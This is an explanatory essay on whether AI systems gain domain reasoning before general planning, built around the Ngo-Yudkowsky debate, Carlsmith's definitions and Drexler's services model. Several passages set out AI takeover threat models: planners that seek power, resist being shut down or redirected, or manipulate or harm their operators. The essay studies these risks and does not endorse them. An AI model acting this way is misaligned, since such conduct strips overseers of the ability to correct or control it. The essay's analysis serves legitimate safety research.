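# Does narrow reasoning appear before general planning as AI models are trained and scaled?

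## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

A language model is a computer program that learns from very large amounts of text, and its abilities do not all appear at once. Reasoning here means solving a hard but well-defined problem in a field such as mathematics or programming. Planning means choosing a course of action towards a goal, carrying it out and changing it when it fails, possibly in new surroundings. AI risk researchers disagree about whether strong reasoning comes well before broad planning. If it does, there will be a period when very capable systems exist but are not yet general agents, and some proposals for making AI safe depend on that period.

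Proving a hard theorem on request is a different task from running a project for months without help, and AI systems can already do the first. In October 2026 an internal research model at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, found a new algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to *n* variables satisfies a logical formula whose clauses each involve three of them. The algorithm runs in time $2^{o(n)}$, meaning that the exponent grows more slowly than *n*. This disproves the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with *n*. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that the model found the core of the algorithm with no human input, using 14 million output tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The proof of the Riemann hypothesis a month later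 is more famous but is a less clear example, because a mathematician, Levent Alpöge, worked on it with Claude, as Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

Examples of the project-runner are harder to find. One recent attempt at something like it is Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a test in which AI models start and run real businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes how Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each ran five businesses, with $1,000 per business, a bank account, a browser, email and no human help. All fifteen businesses lost money, between $18 and $503 each, and they made twelve sales in total. The model with the smallest average loss sold nothing. This is weak evidence about planning, because the test lasted days rather than months, the rules forbade cold outreach,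 and many shops run by people would also have lost money after three days. But it makes the question concrete. Does the system that can prove the theorem have to come before the system that can run the project, or have companies simply trained for theorems first?

### Reasoning, planning and awareness

*Domain reasoning* here means solving well-posed problems within one field, where a person or a program can check the answer. *General planning* means choosing and revising sequences of actions towards a goal across many kinds of situation, including unfamiliar ones. The two overlap somewhat, since a long proof also requires planning, such as deciding which lemma to try and when to give up on an approach, but that planning stays within one field.

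*Agentic ability*, which is what people actually measure, is success at long tasks that take many actions, tools and feedback. The evaluation organisation METR scores it by time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in March 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such abilities have since kept improving rapidly and have become harder to measure. Cotra's figure is based only on software tasks, and a long time horizon on those is good evidence of agentic ability in software but only indirect evidence of general planning.

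In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) defines a form of agency he calls "agentic planning". A system engages in it if it makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world that links actions to their outcomes. The system has to select actions whose outcomes rate highly by its objectives. It doesn't need to use any particular algorithm, as long as it fits this description closely enough for people to predict its behaviour that way. The objectives don't have to be permanent or long-term either, so a system that plans only when somebody gives it a task still counts.

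His second term is "strategic awareness". A planner has it if the models it plans with are broad and accurate enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the real world. Roughly, it could work out about as well as a human could what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off, and it would use the answer in its plans.

Three simple cases show where the borders run.

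A chess engine searches many moves ahead and picks the line that leads to the best position. Carlsmith counts AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays chess, Go and shogi, as an agentic planner. By the definitions used here, though, its ability is domain reasoning, because it can plan only about the board. Carlsmith says AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, lacks strategic awareness for the same reason. So deep but narrow planning can exist without general planning. This is undisputed, but people disagree about whether planning can stay narrow in a system that does original science.

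A chatbot that writes a business plan on request but does not pursue it is not doing agentic planning on Carlsmith's definition, because it is not selecting its outputs to promote objectives of its own. But he leaves open that a text-predicting model does something like agentic planning inside itself while it produces the text, and the text alone may not reveal it. Such hidden planning is called *latent planning*, in which a representation of a later word or goal inside the model causes that word and shapes what comes before it. A chatbot may also fail to act on its plans only because it lacks the tools. If someone connects it to a browser and a bank account, as Andon Labs did, it may start carrying out its plans with no further training.

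A thermostat reliably brings about one outcome, but it does not plan, because it has no model of the room and does not compare courses of action. Carlsmith says he stresses planning partly because people loosely describe thermostats and microwaves as "trying" to do things.

*Situational awareness* is a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, such as whether it is in training, under test or in ordinary use. *Evaluation awareness* is the part of this that involves telling a test from ordinary use. *AI Awareness* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses "situational awareness" more narrowly, for an accurate picture of the external environment and how it will change. It puts a system's knowledge of its own identity and limits under "self-awareness", and its monitoring of its own thinking under "metacognition". The broader usage is more convenient here because the safety arguments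 depend on both self-knowledge and knowledge of surroundings. Strategic awareness requires that a model also use this knowledge in its plans, whereas a model with only situational awareness might recognise that it is in a test and do nothing with the fact.

### How a model gains its abilities

Developers train modern language models in stages, and a model learns different things in each. A well-documented example is Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI with 7 or 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole sequence of stages.

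*Pretraining* comes first and uses by far the most text, up to 5.9 trillion tokens for Olmo 3. The model learns to predict the next token. *Mid-training* continues this on a much smaller and more selective mixture of 100 billion tokens, which the developers chose to improve the model's ability in mathematics, code and factual questions. The mixture also contains some instructions and written-out chains of reasoning, to prepare the model for later training. Further training on long documents lets the model handle about 65,000 tokens at a time. The result is a *base model*, which continues text well but is not yet a good assistant.

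Post-training usually has three parts. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to imitate examples of good answers. In *preference optimisation*, it trains on pairs of answers to the same request, which makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces its own attempts, a program or another grader scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The first 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took roughly 56 days, about 47 for the base model and 9 for everything after it.

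Developers do not all keep to this order. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how post-training changes language models, includes Apertus 1.5, which went through reinforcement learning before preference optimisation, and a variant of Olmo 3 that went straight from base model to reinforcement learning without fine-tuning. The order matters here because it can affect which abilities appear first. Olmo 3 is trained intensively on mathematics in mid-training, while data made specifically for function calling (writing requests that other software executes) is introduced when its conversational version is fine-tuned. If mathematics showed up before tool use in that version, the developers' schedule would explain a good part of it.

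A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of a model at one point in its training. By giving the same test to a series of a model's checkpoints, a researcher can see when an ability appears. Most developers who publish a model's weights publish only the final copy. Two families that researchers use heavily are exceptions: Olmo (earlier OLMo), whose developers released every intermediate checkpoint of Olmo 3, and Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same text in the same order, and saved 154 checkpoints of each. They then repeated the training on a version of the text with near-duplicates removed. Because the text and its order are fixed, differences between the models result from size, and differences between a model's checkpoints result from the amount of training.

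### Three meanings of "before"

"Reasoning comes before planning" can mean that reasoning appears earlier in a single training run, in smaller models, or in systems that companies released earlier. In each case, an ability's *emergence time* is the first checkpoint, model size or date at which a score on that ability passes a stated threshold.

*How2Everything* (2026), a study of how well models write how-to procedures, has scores that make a good worked example. (Writing a procedure is what the chatbot above did, so these are not scores for general planning.)

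| Model | End of pretraining | After mid-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters | 1.59 | 6.39 | 5.96 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion parameters | 10.43 | 22.29 | 27.36 |

With a threshold of 5, the ability emerges in the larger model at step 187,000, a fifth of the way through about 929,000 steps of pretraining. The model scored 4.74 at step 93,000 and 7.10 at step 187,000. The smaller model passes 5 only after mid-training. With a threshold of 20, the ability emerges in the same larger model only after mid-training, and never in the smaller one. Any claim that one ability precedes another therefore depends on the threshold chosen, and sparse checkpoints make the timing even less certain.

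An order in one of the three senses need not hold in the others. Suppose a large model learns to plan in the first tenth of pretraining but learns hard proofs only in reinforcement learning at the end. A smaller model trained on the same recipe might still learn the proofs but never learn to plan. Planning would then come first within the large model's training, but reasoning would come first by model size. Real abilities do differ in how much size they need. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), which tested Pythia models on words with more than one meaning, found that the 410-million-parameter model did nearly as well as the one with 12 billion. Biderman and colleagues, by contrast, found an effect that depended on both model size and training time. A model's accuracy on a task correlated with how often the task's terms occurred in its training text, but this correlation appeared only after 45%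 of training and was largely absent from models below 2.8 billion parameters.

Calendar time is the loosest of the three, because a developer can change the data, rewards, tools and budget between releases. These changes can matter a great deal, even between models of the same size. Ettinger and colleagues compare OLMo 2 Instruct and Olmo 3.1 Think, two 32-billion-parameter models from successive generations of the same family. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, the older model scores 4.6 and the newer one 80.6. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, they score 85.8 and 93.8. With a threshold of 80 on both tests, instruction-following came a generation before competition mathematics. This is weak evidence for a general order of development, because the newer model had a different recipe with far more training in step-by-step reasoning, and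 because a score of 80 does not represent the same level of ability on both tests. Any comparison between a proof and a months-long project has the same problem.

Open models make the question testable, within limits. Pythia's checkpoints cover only pretraining, and even its largest model is far too weak for hard proofs or long projects. Olmo 3 is much stronger at reasoning and also has checkpoints from later training stages, but some related models have no single training path. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2 each combine several copies that went through mid-training separately, so *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) uses one copy to represent the series. The strongest commercial models have no public checkpoints, so outsiders can study only the order in which abilities appear across releases.

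### Why the order matters

Carlsmith's argument for catastrophic risk is about systems that combine advanced capabilities with agentic planning and strategic awareness, because such a system could work out that gaining power over people would serve its objectives. A system that is very good at chemistry or proofs but lacks the other two properties can do harm, but it will not try to stop people from correcting it. Carlsmith expects both kinds of system to exist at the same time and thinks the safer kind may help manage the risk, and this help would be most useful early. If strong domain reasoning arrives years before general planning, people could use the safer systems to work out how to control the dangerous ones before those are built. If the gap is a few weeks, there is little time to do this, and if there is no gap, people already need to guard against the system doing the safety research.

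There are three main views. The first is that domain reasoning appears well before general planning, so the useful period is real. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, roughly defended this view in a debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk. The second, which is closer to Yudkowsky's, is that reasoning well enough to solve the problems that matter requires general planning. The third is that neither ability naturally comes first, and developers determine the order by what they train for.

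## The case that reasoning comes well before general planning

In a series of written conversations in September 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky debated whether people could build AIs that understand the world much better than humans do but are much less agentic. Ngo thought this was plausible. He used "agency" to mean, roughly, having large-scale motivations and being able to pursue them over long periods, which is close to general planning with motives added.

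Ngo noted that people once treated chess as the pinnacle of human reasoning, but the algorithm that mastered it turned out to be "essentially useless for real-world tasks". Go required more flexible learning, but the systems that beat human players were still nowhere near doing anything else. He put protein folding and the fast-moving strategy video games StarCraft and Dota in the same class. In a write-up of his views that he and Yudkowsky annotated, Ngo expected this pattern to continue until after AIs were superhuman at theorem-proving, programming, many other white-collar jobs and many types of scientific research.

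The mathematical part of this forecast looks good now that Alpöge and Claude have proved the Riemann hypothesis, as Williams reported in 2026. That doesn't favour Ngo by much, though, because Yudkowsky had said he was comfortable with an AI proving it too. Each system on Ngo's list also learned a single task with a clear score, whereas the AIs that now prove theorems are language models that also write code and browse the web. A Claude model even ran some of Andon Labs' loss-making shops. As Ngo expected, AIs have solved hard problems while still being poor at running projects, but these AIs are far broader than a Go program. The history of Go programs is therefore a poor guide to how long broad systems will stay bad at planning, so Ngo's case depends heavily on his reasons for expecting the pattern to last.

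### Memorising and understanding

Yudkowsky thought that GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, had memorised many shallow patterns. Ngo replied that pattern-memorisation and general intelligence lie on a continuous spectrum. He argued that to memorise more patterns, a model has to represent them more abstractly and infer some parts from others. If the patterns come from the real world, the model gradually builds up a picture of that world. He went further in a 2022 interview with Filan, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, and suggested that explicit reasoning is itself a kind of pattern matching, using patterns that have the right sort of justification.

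If this is right, a model can gradually become a strong scientist without first needing a special faculty that might also give it the ability to plan.

Ngo admitted that he had arrived at this view after the fact, and that his view had been closer to Yudkowsky's before the GPT models appeared. Later progress gives it some support. Olmo 3 began by predicting text, as GPT-3 did, and became a strong reasoner with further training. But this premise alone doesn't show that reasoning comes well before general planning. Books and websites are full of people making plans, so a model that learns to reason by absorbing patterns in text could learn to plan in the same way. Both abilities could develop smoothly, and either could come first.

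When Ngo and Yudkowsky returned to the subject, Ngo gave another reason to expect narrow systems to get far in science. People of low intelligence have whatever general faculty separates humans from chimpanzees, yet they contribute almost nothing to research. Ngo expected AIs to beat such people at science before becoming fully general, and he thought it would be a strange coincidence if the limit of narrow AI then fell in the small range between them and Einstein. Yudkowsky suspected that the limit was below that range. Models have since gone well past that level in mathematics, as the 3-SAT algorithm shows, but this refutes Yudkowsky only if those models lack much general intelligence, which is the point in dispute.

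### The chimpanzee argument

Humans are the only known species that does science, and also the one that took over the planet. Chimpanzees, our close relatives, did neither. An obvious explanation is that human ancestors acquired a new way of thinking that made both possible. If so, an AI that acquires it for science might also gain the abilities that let humans take over the planet.

Ngo doubted that there was any such change, because human and chimpanzee brains are very similar and the two lineages separated too recently for evolution to have redesigned much. He thought smaller differences were enough. Humans have bigger brains, grow up in a rich culture, and have a range of minor adaptations in motivation and attention, such as infants' focus on language and mimicry, that make them much better at learning from others. On this account, chimpanzees have fairly general intelligence but did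 not evolve to apply it to technology, because they had no accumulating culture in which technological skill would have been useful. Culture accumulates only if each generation copies the last accurately enough, so a modest improvement in copying could have a very large effect. AIs learn from human culture from the beginning, so Ngo did not expect later systems to make a similar jump.

What a system is selected or trained to do affects the order in which its abilities appear. Human ancestors had to spend their days surviving rather than doing mathematics. Their genes could pass on very little knowledge, so each person had to learn about the world afresh, which favoured people who could cope with new tasks. Ngo thought both facts made humans more agentic than they would otherwise have been. An AI trained on text and mathematics problems learns under different conditions.

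Ngo claimed that a species no more intelligent than chimpanzees, but as well adapted to abstract reasoning as chimpanzees are to physical survival, would be superhuman at scientific research. He also considered an AI that has learned only to answer questions and does so at a human level. He thought that getting it to match people at a range of real-world tasks, without training it on them, would be more like teaching chimpanzees to do science than like teaching an adult a new subject.

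There is little direct evidence for this. A few families have raised chimpanzees (Washoe is the best known), and Ngo called the results moderately impressive but very uncertain, and probably biased towards positive findings. He suggested feral children as a fairer comparison with wild chimpanzees, but noted that abuse or existing disabilities may explain how those children turned out. He also conceded that the imaginary species may not add much to people's intuitions about AI.

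Beth Barnes, who commented on a draft, raised what seems the most damaging objection. She suggested that predicting the world and influencing it may be much more alike than surviving in a chimpanzee troop and doing science are. A chimpanzee gets no practice at anything like physics, whereas a model that can explain how to register a company, find suppliers and answer a complaint already has much of the knowledge it would need to run a company. Ngo replied that Yudkowsky's position made a stronger claim than hers, so her point did little to support it. That may be true, but it doesn't answer her objection.

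Carl Shulman, another participant, argued that even if culture was a one-off, other small improvements could have very large effects, such as a lower error rate at each step of a long chain of reasoning. A worker who gets each step right 99% of the time, and never notices mistakes, will complete a thousand-step job about once in 23,000 attempts. At 99.9%, the worker will succeed more than one time in three. A model could therefore look hopeless at long projects until shortly before it became useful at them. Better reliability would also help with long proofs, so Shulman's point weakens the case for a long gap between reasoning and planning more than the case for reasoning coming first.

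### Why long-term training is slow

Ngo expected three kinds of training to contribute to general AI:

- Self-supervised training, in which a model learns to predict text, code or video.
- Task-based reinforcement learning, which rewards it for doing well on bounded tasks.
- Open-ended reinforcement learning, which rewards it for achieving long-term goals in rich environments.

Most of the catastrophes he worried about would come from open-ended training, which he also expected to be the slowest to arrive. If the reward depends on how a company is doing after a year, each round of feedback takes a year. Simulations could shorten the wait, but he expected developers to find it hard to build rich enough ones (Yudkowsky did not). He expected task-based training to have changed the world by then.

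Ngo illustrated the result with an AI scientist that has learned to run experiments lasting hours or days. It understands the data very well, but if it runs for a month, it forgets what it is doing, because nobody trained it in long-term memory. He thought that being a chief executive depended on abilities like this much more than mathematics did.

He also said he would have been less optimistic if developers could not get language models to reason without first training them in complex environments. GPT-3 could already do some reasoning from text alone. Current reasoning models depend much more on reinforcement learning, but a mathematics problem with a checkable answer is a bounded task in his sense, so developments have supported his optimism on this point.

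But bounded tasks can get longer. A programming job that takes a person a full day has a definite end and a clear test of success, yet a model that learns to do it must keep track of its work, recover from errors and decide what to try next. There is no clear length at which such training becomes open-ended. Skills may also extend to tasks longer than those used in training. When Yudkowsky brought up a language model that had trained on sequences of a few hundred tokens and then worked on sequences of about 4,000, Ngo said that a tenfold increase did not surprise him. The same increase would take an AI scientist from being reliable for a week to being reliable for more than two months.

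Ngo's own picture of progress allows for this. He told Filan that he expected AIs to outdo humans at a wide range of tasks lasting five minutes, an hour or possibly a day before they could do strategically vital tasks that take six months or a year, such as starting a company or doing long-term research. But he thought going from a week to a couple of months wouldn't be much harder than going from a day to a week. Cotra estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours on software tasks by March 2026, so the rest of the period Ngo described may consist of a few steps of roughly equal difficulty.

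### How agentic is the first AI that can do it?

Some arguments that AI is dangerous claim that most plans that would succeed in curing cancer involve gaining resources and influence, so anyone who searches for an AI that can produce such a plan will probably end up with a dangerous agent. Ngo responded by applying the same argument to a progression of tasks: beat a grandmaster at chess, write a poem as good as Shakespeare's, solve the Riemann hypothesis, found a billion-dollar company, cure cancer, found a ten-trillion-dollar company, take over the United States, solve the alignment problem (getting AIs to do what people intend), and take over the galaxy.

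The argument has the same structure for each task. It clearly fails for chess, since chess engines exist and are harmless. Ngo thought it very likely failed for the poem and guessed that it failed for the Riemann hypothesis. He was willing to grant it for conquering the galaxy. That left the tasks in between, and he asked why curing cancer would be more like conquering the galaxy than like playing chess.

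One answer Ngo received was that the danger depends on how hard a task is and how entangled it is with the real world. On this view, a safe system could probably solve the Riemann hypothesis, then still open, because the problem was hard but isolated, whereas founding a huge company was both hard and entangled. Ngo found this sensible but questioned why danger should begin at that level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level.

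Ngo asked how agentic the *first* AI able to do a given task would be. A very intelligent and very agentic AI would be dangerous whatever task it received, even chess, so imagining one at work on cancer reveals little about cancer research. He hoped that for at least one task useful enough to help prevent a catastrophe, the first capable AI would not be very agentic, and his preferred candidate was alignment research. Because the question is about timing, evidence can bear on it. It also has a separate answer for each task. A reassuring answer for the Riemann hypothesis doesn't carry over to cancer, which requires choosing experiments and acting on the results.

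Ngo expected an AI that does groundbreaking science to have a *comparative advantage* in science, meaning that its lead over humans would be larger there, or its deficit smaller, than in tasks like taking over the world. He did not expect it to be narrow by present standards. Part of his reasoning, which he gave to Filan, was that humans are specialised for expanding into new areas, gathering resources, hunting and fighting, but not for mathematics or economics. An AI should therefore overtake people at research more easily than at seeking power.

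He used evolution as an illustration, since the first animals to take over the world had not yet proved the Riemann hypothesis. One reader objected that they may not have been very interested in proving it. A fair test would compare a history in which humanity's main goal was to prove the hypothesis with one in which its main goal was conquest. In AI too, the order in which abilities arrive partly reflects what people were trying to build.

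A comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a long gap. Suppose an AI's skill at science, relative to the best humans, is four times its skill at gaining power, and both skills double at the same rate. The AI will then pass the best humans at science two doublings before it passes them at gaining power. That gives people two years to use the safer system if each doubling takes a year, but only six months if each takes three months.

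Ngo conceded that his argument stops being useful at some point, because a sufficiently general and agentic system could take over the world fairly easily even if it were still better at science than at taking over. He also agreed with Yudkowsky that, at very high levels of intelligence, it becomes unnatural for a system to reason about everything as a means to its ends while making an exception for people. His claim covers only systems that are slightly to significantly better than humans.

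Within that range, Ngo questioned the view that coherent goals will arrive no later than superhuman science. Thinking accurately has a logical structure, and so does pursuing goals coherently, for instance by avoiding shutdown. He asked why an AI wouldn't learn something close to the first structure well before the second. A common reply is that the two are fundamentally the same. Ngo compared this to someone before the industrial revolution reasoning that, because matter and energy are fundamentally the same, people who master huge amounts of energy will soon be making huge amounts of matter. The premise is true, but the conversion rate is very low. Even at perfect efficiency, making one kilogram of matter would take the output of a one-gigawatt power station for nearly three years. So a deep connection between two abilities doesn't settle how far apart they arrive. This is only an analogy,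 and nobody has measured the equivalent rate between science and coherent goals.

### Services instead of agents

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) predicted a similar order, using an argument that depends less on how minds work. He observed that companies mostly sell AI as services, such as translation or speech recognition, and expected these services to expand until they covered nearly everything people want done, including developing new services. He called the result *Comprehensive AI Services*. Some services would be agents with bounded jobs. General agents that pursue open-ended goals would come later, if at all, and by then the services would already provide most of what people might want from such agents.

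Translation is Drexler's main example. A perfect translator might need superhuman knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, but its job is only to turn one text into another. If developers optimise it for quality and efficiency, it should use its computation for translating and none for planning for the future. Drexler applied the same reasoning to AI research, which people can break into tasks and automate one at a time. AI could then speed up its own improvement without any single system rewriting itself.

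Ngo replied to Drexler in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), two years before his debate with Yudkowsky. He accepted that AI services will probably replace humans at most cognitively difficult jobs well before any single system can do nearly everything, but he doubted that this arrangement would last. He argued that many complex tasks do not divide neatly. While writing the piece, for example, he had to keep his overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went. If many services need the same faculties, it is cheaper to build one system that has them all. Somebody must also combine the services for each new task, and an AI that did this well would need a broad understanding of the world and the ability to oversee long plans. Companies would also have a reason to do without a chief executive who could no longer improve on an AI's advice.

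These objections also apply to Ngo's later case, because the same savings give companies a reason to turn a good scientific reasoner into an agent as soon as they can. Language models have already confirmed part of what he said about shared faculties, since one model now translates, writes code and answers medical questions. By 2023 Drexler thought that language models might have made general agents easier to build than he had supposed, and that someone would probably build them. He still knew of no persuasive argument that such agents would be worth more than a collection of task-focused systems.

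## The case that hard reasoning cannot be had without planning

Yudkowsky doubted that people could get a superhuman scientist without also getting a planner. Ngo asked him whether an AI might understand the world much better than humans do while being much less agentic. Yudkowsky replied that hard problems share a structure, in which the solver needs to find an input $x$ whose result, $R(x)$, gets a high score, $S(R(x))$.

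In chess, $x$ is a move, $R$ is the rules and the opponent's replies, and $S$ is high for a win. In mathematics, $x$ is a string of symbols, and $R$ and $S$ amount to a proof checker that accepts or rejects it. In cancer research, $x$ is a series of experiments, trials and purchases, $R$ is the world, including tumours, patients and suppliers, and $S$ depends on how many people recover. Finding a good $x$ in cancer research means choosing actions for their consequences, which is planning, even if people think of the task as purely intellectual.

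Yudkowsky's claim was about what ordinary training would find first. A hard problem contains many subproblems, and he expected training to find one set of overlapping skills that handles all of them before it found a separate trick for each. Skills that general would work on other problems too. He compared this to a system that learns to drive red cars and can then drive blue ones without being trained to. He did not claim that a scientist without general planning is impossible. He thought that people who understood minds well enough could build even a superintelligence that believes 2 + 2 = 5.

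Yudkowsky had some evidence for this. Natural selection favored human ancestors who were good at things like chipping hand axes and outwitting each other, and the resulting brains could also design nuclear power plants. The economist Robin Hanson had expected that developers would need to train AIs separately for each domain, but GPT-3 turned out to be more general than even Yudkowsky had argued.

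The car comparison assumes what it is meant to support, though. Everyone already knows that a car's colour makes no difference to driving, but the dispute is about whether a proof and a long project differ as little as that. GPT-3 showed that one model can learn many subjects, but not that skill at proofs carries over to projects. Ngo also saw a bias in the other direction, because people who don't know how abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed that this happens, and said that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears would be too ready to assume that anything able to see can also hear.

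### Why a list of plans might be dangerous

Ngo's series of tasks, from chess to taking over the galaxy, was a response to an argument about curing cancer. In full, the argument goes like this:

1. Imagine a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. Nearly all of them fail.
2. Most of the plans that work rely on the same method, which is to choose actions for their consequences. The method is short to describe and helps with almost any goal, so it turns up all over the list.
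3. Money, equipment and influence also help with almost any goal, so plans that work tend to involve acquiring them.
4. Human values are complicated, and a plan can be good at acquiring resources without respecting them. Most ways of acquiring resources therefore damage something people care about.
5. Nothing so far depends on who chooses the plan or carries it out. An AI that only prints plans is searching the same list as an AI that acts.

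People may not be able to read the plans and reject the bad ones, because they may not be able to tell which are bad and there may be too many to read. If one plan in ten billion is good and each takes ten hours to assess, one person would need about 11 million years to assess ten billion of them.

Learning algorithms can find very rare solutions by moving towards the better of two attempts, so rarity alone doesn't show that finding a solution requires planning. People have trained a simulated robot to do a backflip this way, which works because anyone can see which attempt looks more like a backflip. But judging which of two cancer research programmes is closer to succeeding may be nearly as hard as designing one.

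The second step has a different weakness, which is that it is plausible only for short plans. For every short plan that amounts to "build a good planner and do what it decides", there is a very long plan that contains no planner and just lists what the planner would have done. For the argument to work, there must be some reason why nobody could write the long plans.

### A programme of experiments

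The usual reason is that the world is too unpredictable. Suppose a laboratory wants a drug for a particular tumour and expects to need 20 rounds of experiments, each with five possible outcomes. A complete plan has to specify one experiment for the first round, five for the second, 25 for the third, and so on, for a total of about 24 trillion experiments, nearly all for situations that will never arise. Real biology is even harder to plan for, because it will also produce results that nobody thought to list.

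The laboratory could shorten the plan to one sentence: after each round, run the experiment that will best distinguish between the remaining explanations. But that plan is short only because it leaves the reasoning to whoever carries it out, who has to think of explanations, predict what each implies for many possible experiments, and compare those predictions.

Nate Soares, who moderated the debate and shares much of Yudkowsky's view, argued in his notes on it that a plan which succeeds whatever obstacles arise must contain ways of correcting course. His example, in Ngo and Yudkowsky's published exchange, is a plan for a start-up that works nearly every time because it includes general methods for recognising and responding to competitors. He accepted that nobody has to write the whole plan in advance, since a system can replan as events unfold. But he counted that system as a plan too,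 as he did any team of people and AIs that replans together. If such a plan works, it reliably steers events towards some target, and it may then treat people's attempts to shut it down or redirect it as further obstacles.

Some plans with an enormous number of branches can still be reduced to a simple rule. A laboratory might test 10,000 compounds, keep those that kill tumour cells and spare healthy ones, and repeat the test at half the dose. The first round alone has $2^{10{,}000}$ possible outcomes, yet a simple machine can follow the rule. Whether a plan needs a reasoner therefore depends on whether a simple rule can deal with the surprises, not on the number of branches. If a compound works in a dish but fails in mice because the liver breaks it down, the screening rule doesn't cover what to do next, so someone has to work it out.

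The planner could be a person. Soares is right that the whole team is planning, but the AI itself doesn't have to. An AI might predict which molecules will bind to a protein while researchers decide what to try next. Ngo thought this kind of human help could let less general AIs achieve much more. The arrangement stops working when choosing the next step is too hard for people, or when people are too slow. Laboratories would then have a strong reason to give the planning to the AI as well.

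### The external switch

Yudkowsky put the point about plans more bluntly in a comment on Ngo's write-up. He wrote that an AI that produces plans but doesn't carry them out becomes an agent if someone adds "an external switch that routes its outputs to a motor", and concluded that its internal workings can hardly be very different from an agent's.

In their earlier conversations, Ngo suggested a planner even further removed from action. It would take a goal and a description of a real or imaginary situation and return a plan. Ngo thought such a system would reason about consequences without trying to bring any about.

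Yudkowsky accepted that this design was coherent and probably somewhat safer. But he doubted that training on imaginary situations would reliably produce a system that cares only about imaginary situations. A plan that would kill its readers in the imaginary world might also kill its readers in this one. And if someone gave the planner a description of the actual world, it would become the dangerous system he feared, without any internal change.

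Ngo then proposed an AI that outputs only short, high-level plans, which would leave less room for manipulating whoever carries them out. Yudkowsky replied that he could already write a very safe program of that kind, which prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!" He thought the danger comes from the work of finding a plan worth following, because that requires the AI to understand many complicated things about the world. Ngo hoped training could produce a system that spends 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating people. Yudkowsky thought a system able to design nanomachines would be lethal if it spent even 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators.

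The switch argument is persuasive for an AI whose plans would already work in the real world. It is much weaker for one that answers narrower questions, since connecting a chess engine to a robotic arm only gives it the ability to move the pieces. Carrying out a plan also takes skills that writing one does not, such as noticing that a supplier has stopped replying and remembering in week six what it promised in week one. The models in Andon Labs' test had the tools they needed, but every shop still lost money. How much extra training would fix this is an empirical question.

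Ngo later clarified that he meant AIs that answer questions. Yudkowsky said his objection applied just as much to them, and asked what restricted set of questions would be enough to save the world without giving the AI dangerously general abilities. This is a different kind of objection because it concerns which problems people need AIs to solve. It leaves open the possibility that an AI could answer many other hard questions without being a planner.

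### What Yudkowsky conceded

Ngo wrote that Yudkowsky seemed not to share his forecast of superhuman but narrow AIs. Yudkowsky replied, "I'm pretty fine with something proving the Riemann Hypothesis before the world ends." He was "not so fine" with something designing nanomachinery that protein-built factories could make. He called these "legitimately different orders of problem" and added that only the second could have a decisive effect on the world.

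Yudkowsky had explained part of the difference about three weeks earlier. Human mathematics involves goals, because people prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones, so an artificial mathematician would need something to direct its search. But he thought an outer program like AlphaZero's might do this without being able to reflect on itself, so a superhuman theorem-prover that was not agentic seemed plausible to him. A system that had memorised a huge number of shallow proof patterns and searched very deeply might even prove something slightly beyond human reach, such as the ABC conjecture in number theory. He was not sure this would work, but his view of intelligence did not rule it out.

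He thought science was harder than mathematics to separate from planning. A computer can check a formal proof, but people have to understand and judge a scientific result. A scientist also has to form hypotheses about the real world and usually has to design experiments, which means searching for a setup whose outcome depends on which hypothesis is true. He placed the analysis of data that an AI had no part in producing, such as results from a particle collider, between mathematics and this kind of science. He thought such an AI would be more dangerous than a pure mathematician but perhaps less dangerous than one that does experiments.

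So the two sides disagree mainly about problems that are entangled with the world, and much less about isolated ones. A problem is isolated if people can specify $R$ and $S$ completely, so that the search never has to consider anything else. It is entangled if $R$ includes things that nobody can fully describe, such as how other people will react. An isolated search can be harmless even when it is enormous. For example, with unlimited computing power, someone could find the smallest logic gate by simulating every arrangement of up to 100 atoms, and none of those arrangements would be large enough to contain a dangerous reasoner.

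The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Williams reported in 2026 is consistent with this concession. Claude worked on an isolated problem, but it had learned from text about the whole world. The proof therefore can't show that AIs will master mathematics without learning anything they would need for planning.

Yudkowsky also thought the concession had little practical value. He believed that once a few developers had general AI, they would have between three months and two years to stop everyone else from building a version that destroys the world, and he knew of no theorem whose proof would achieve that. He thought Ngo's preferred task, alignment research, was even more dangerous than designing nanomachines, because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. Someone could accept his claims about planning but reject this argument, for example because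 they think slower, less dramatic help from AI would be enough.

### Where the line falls

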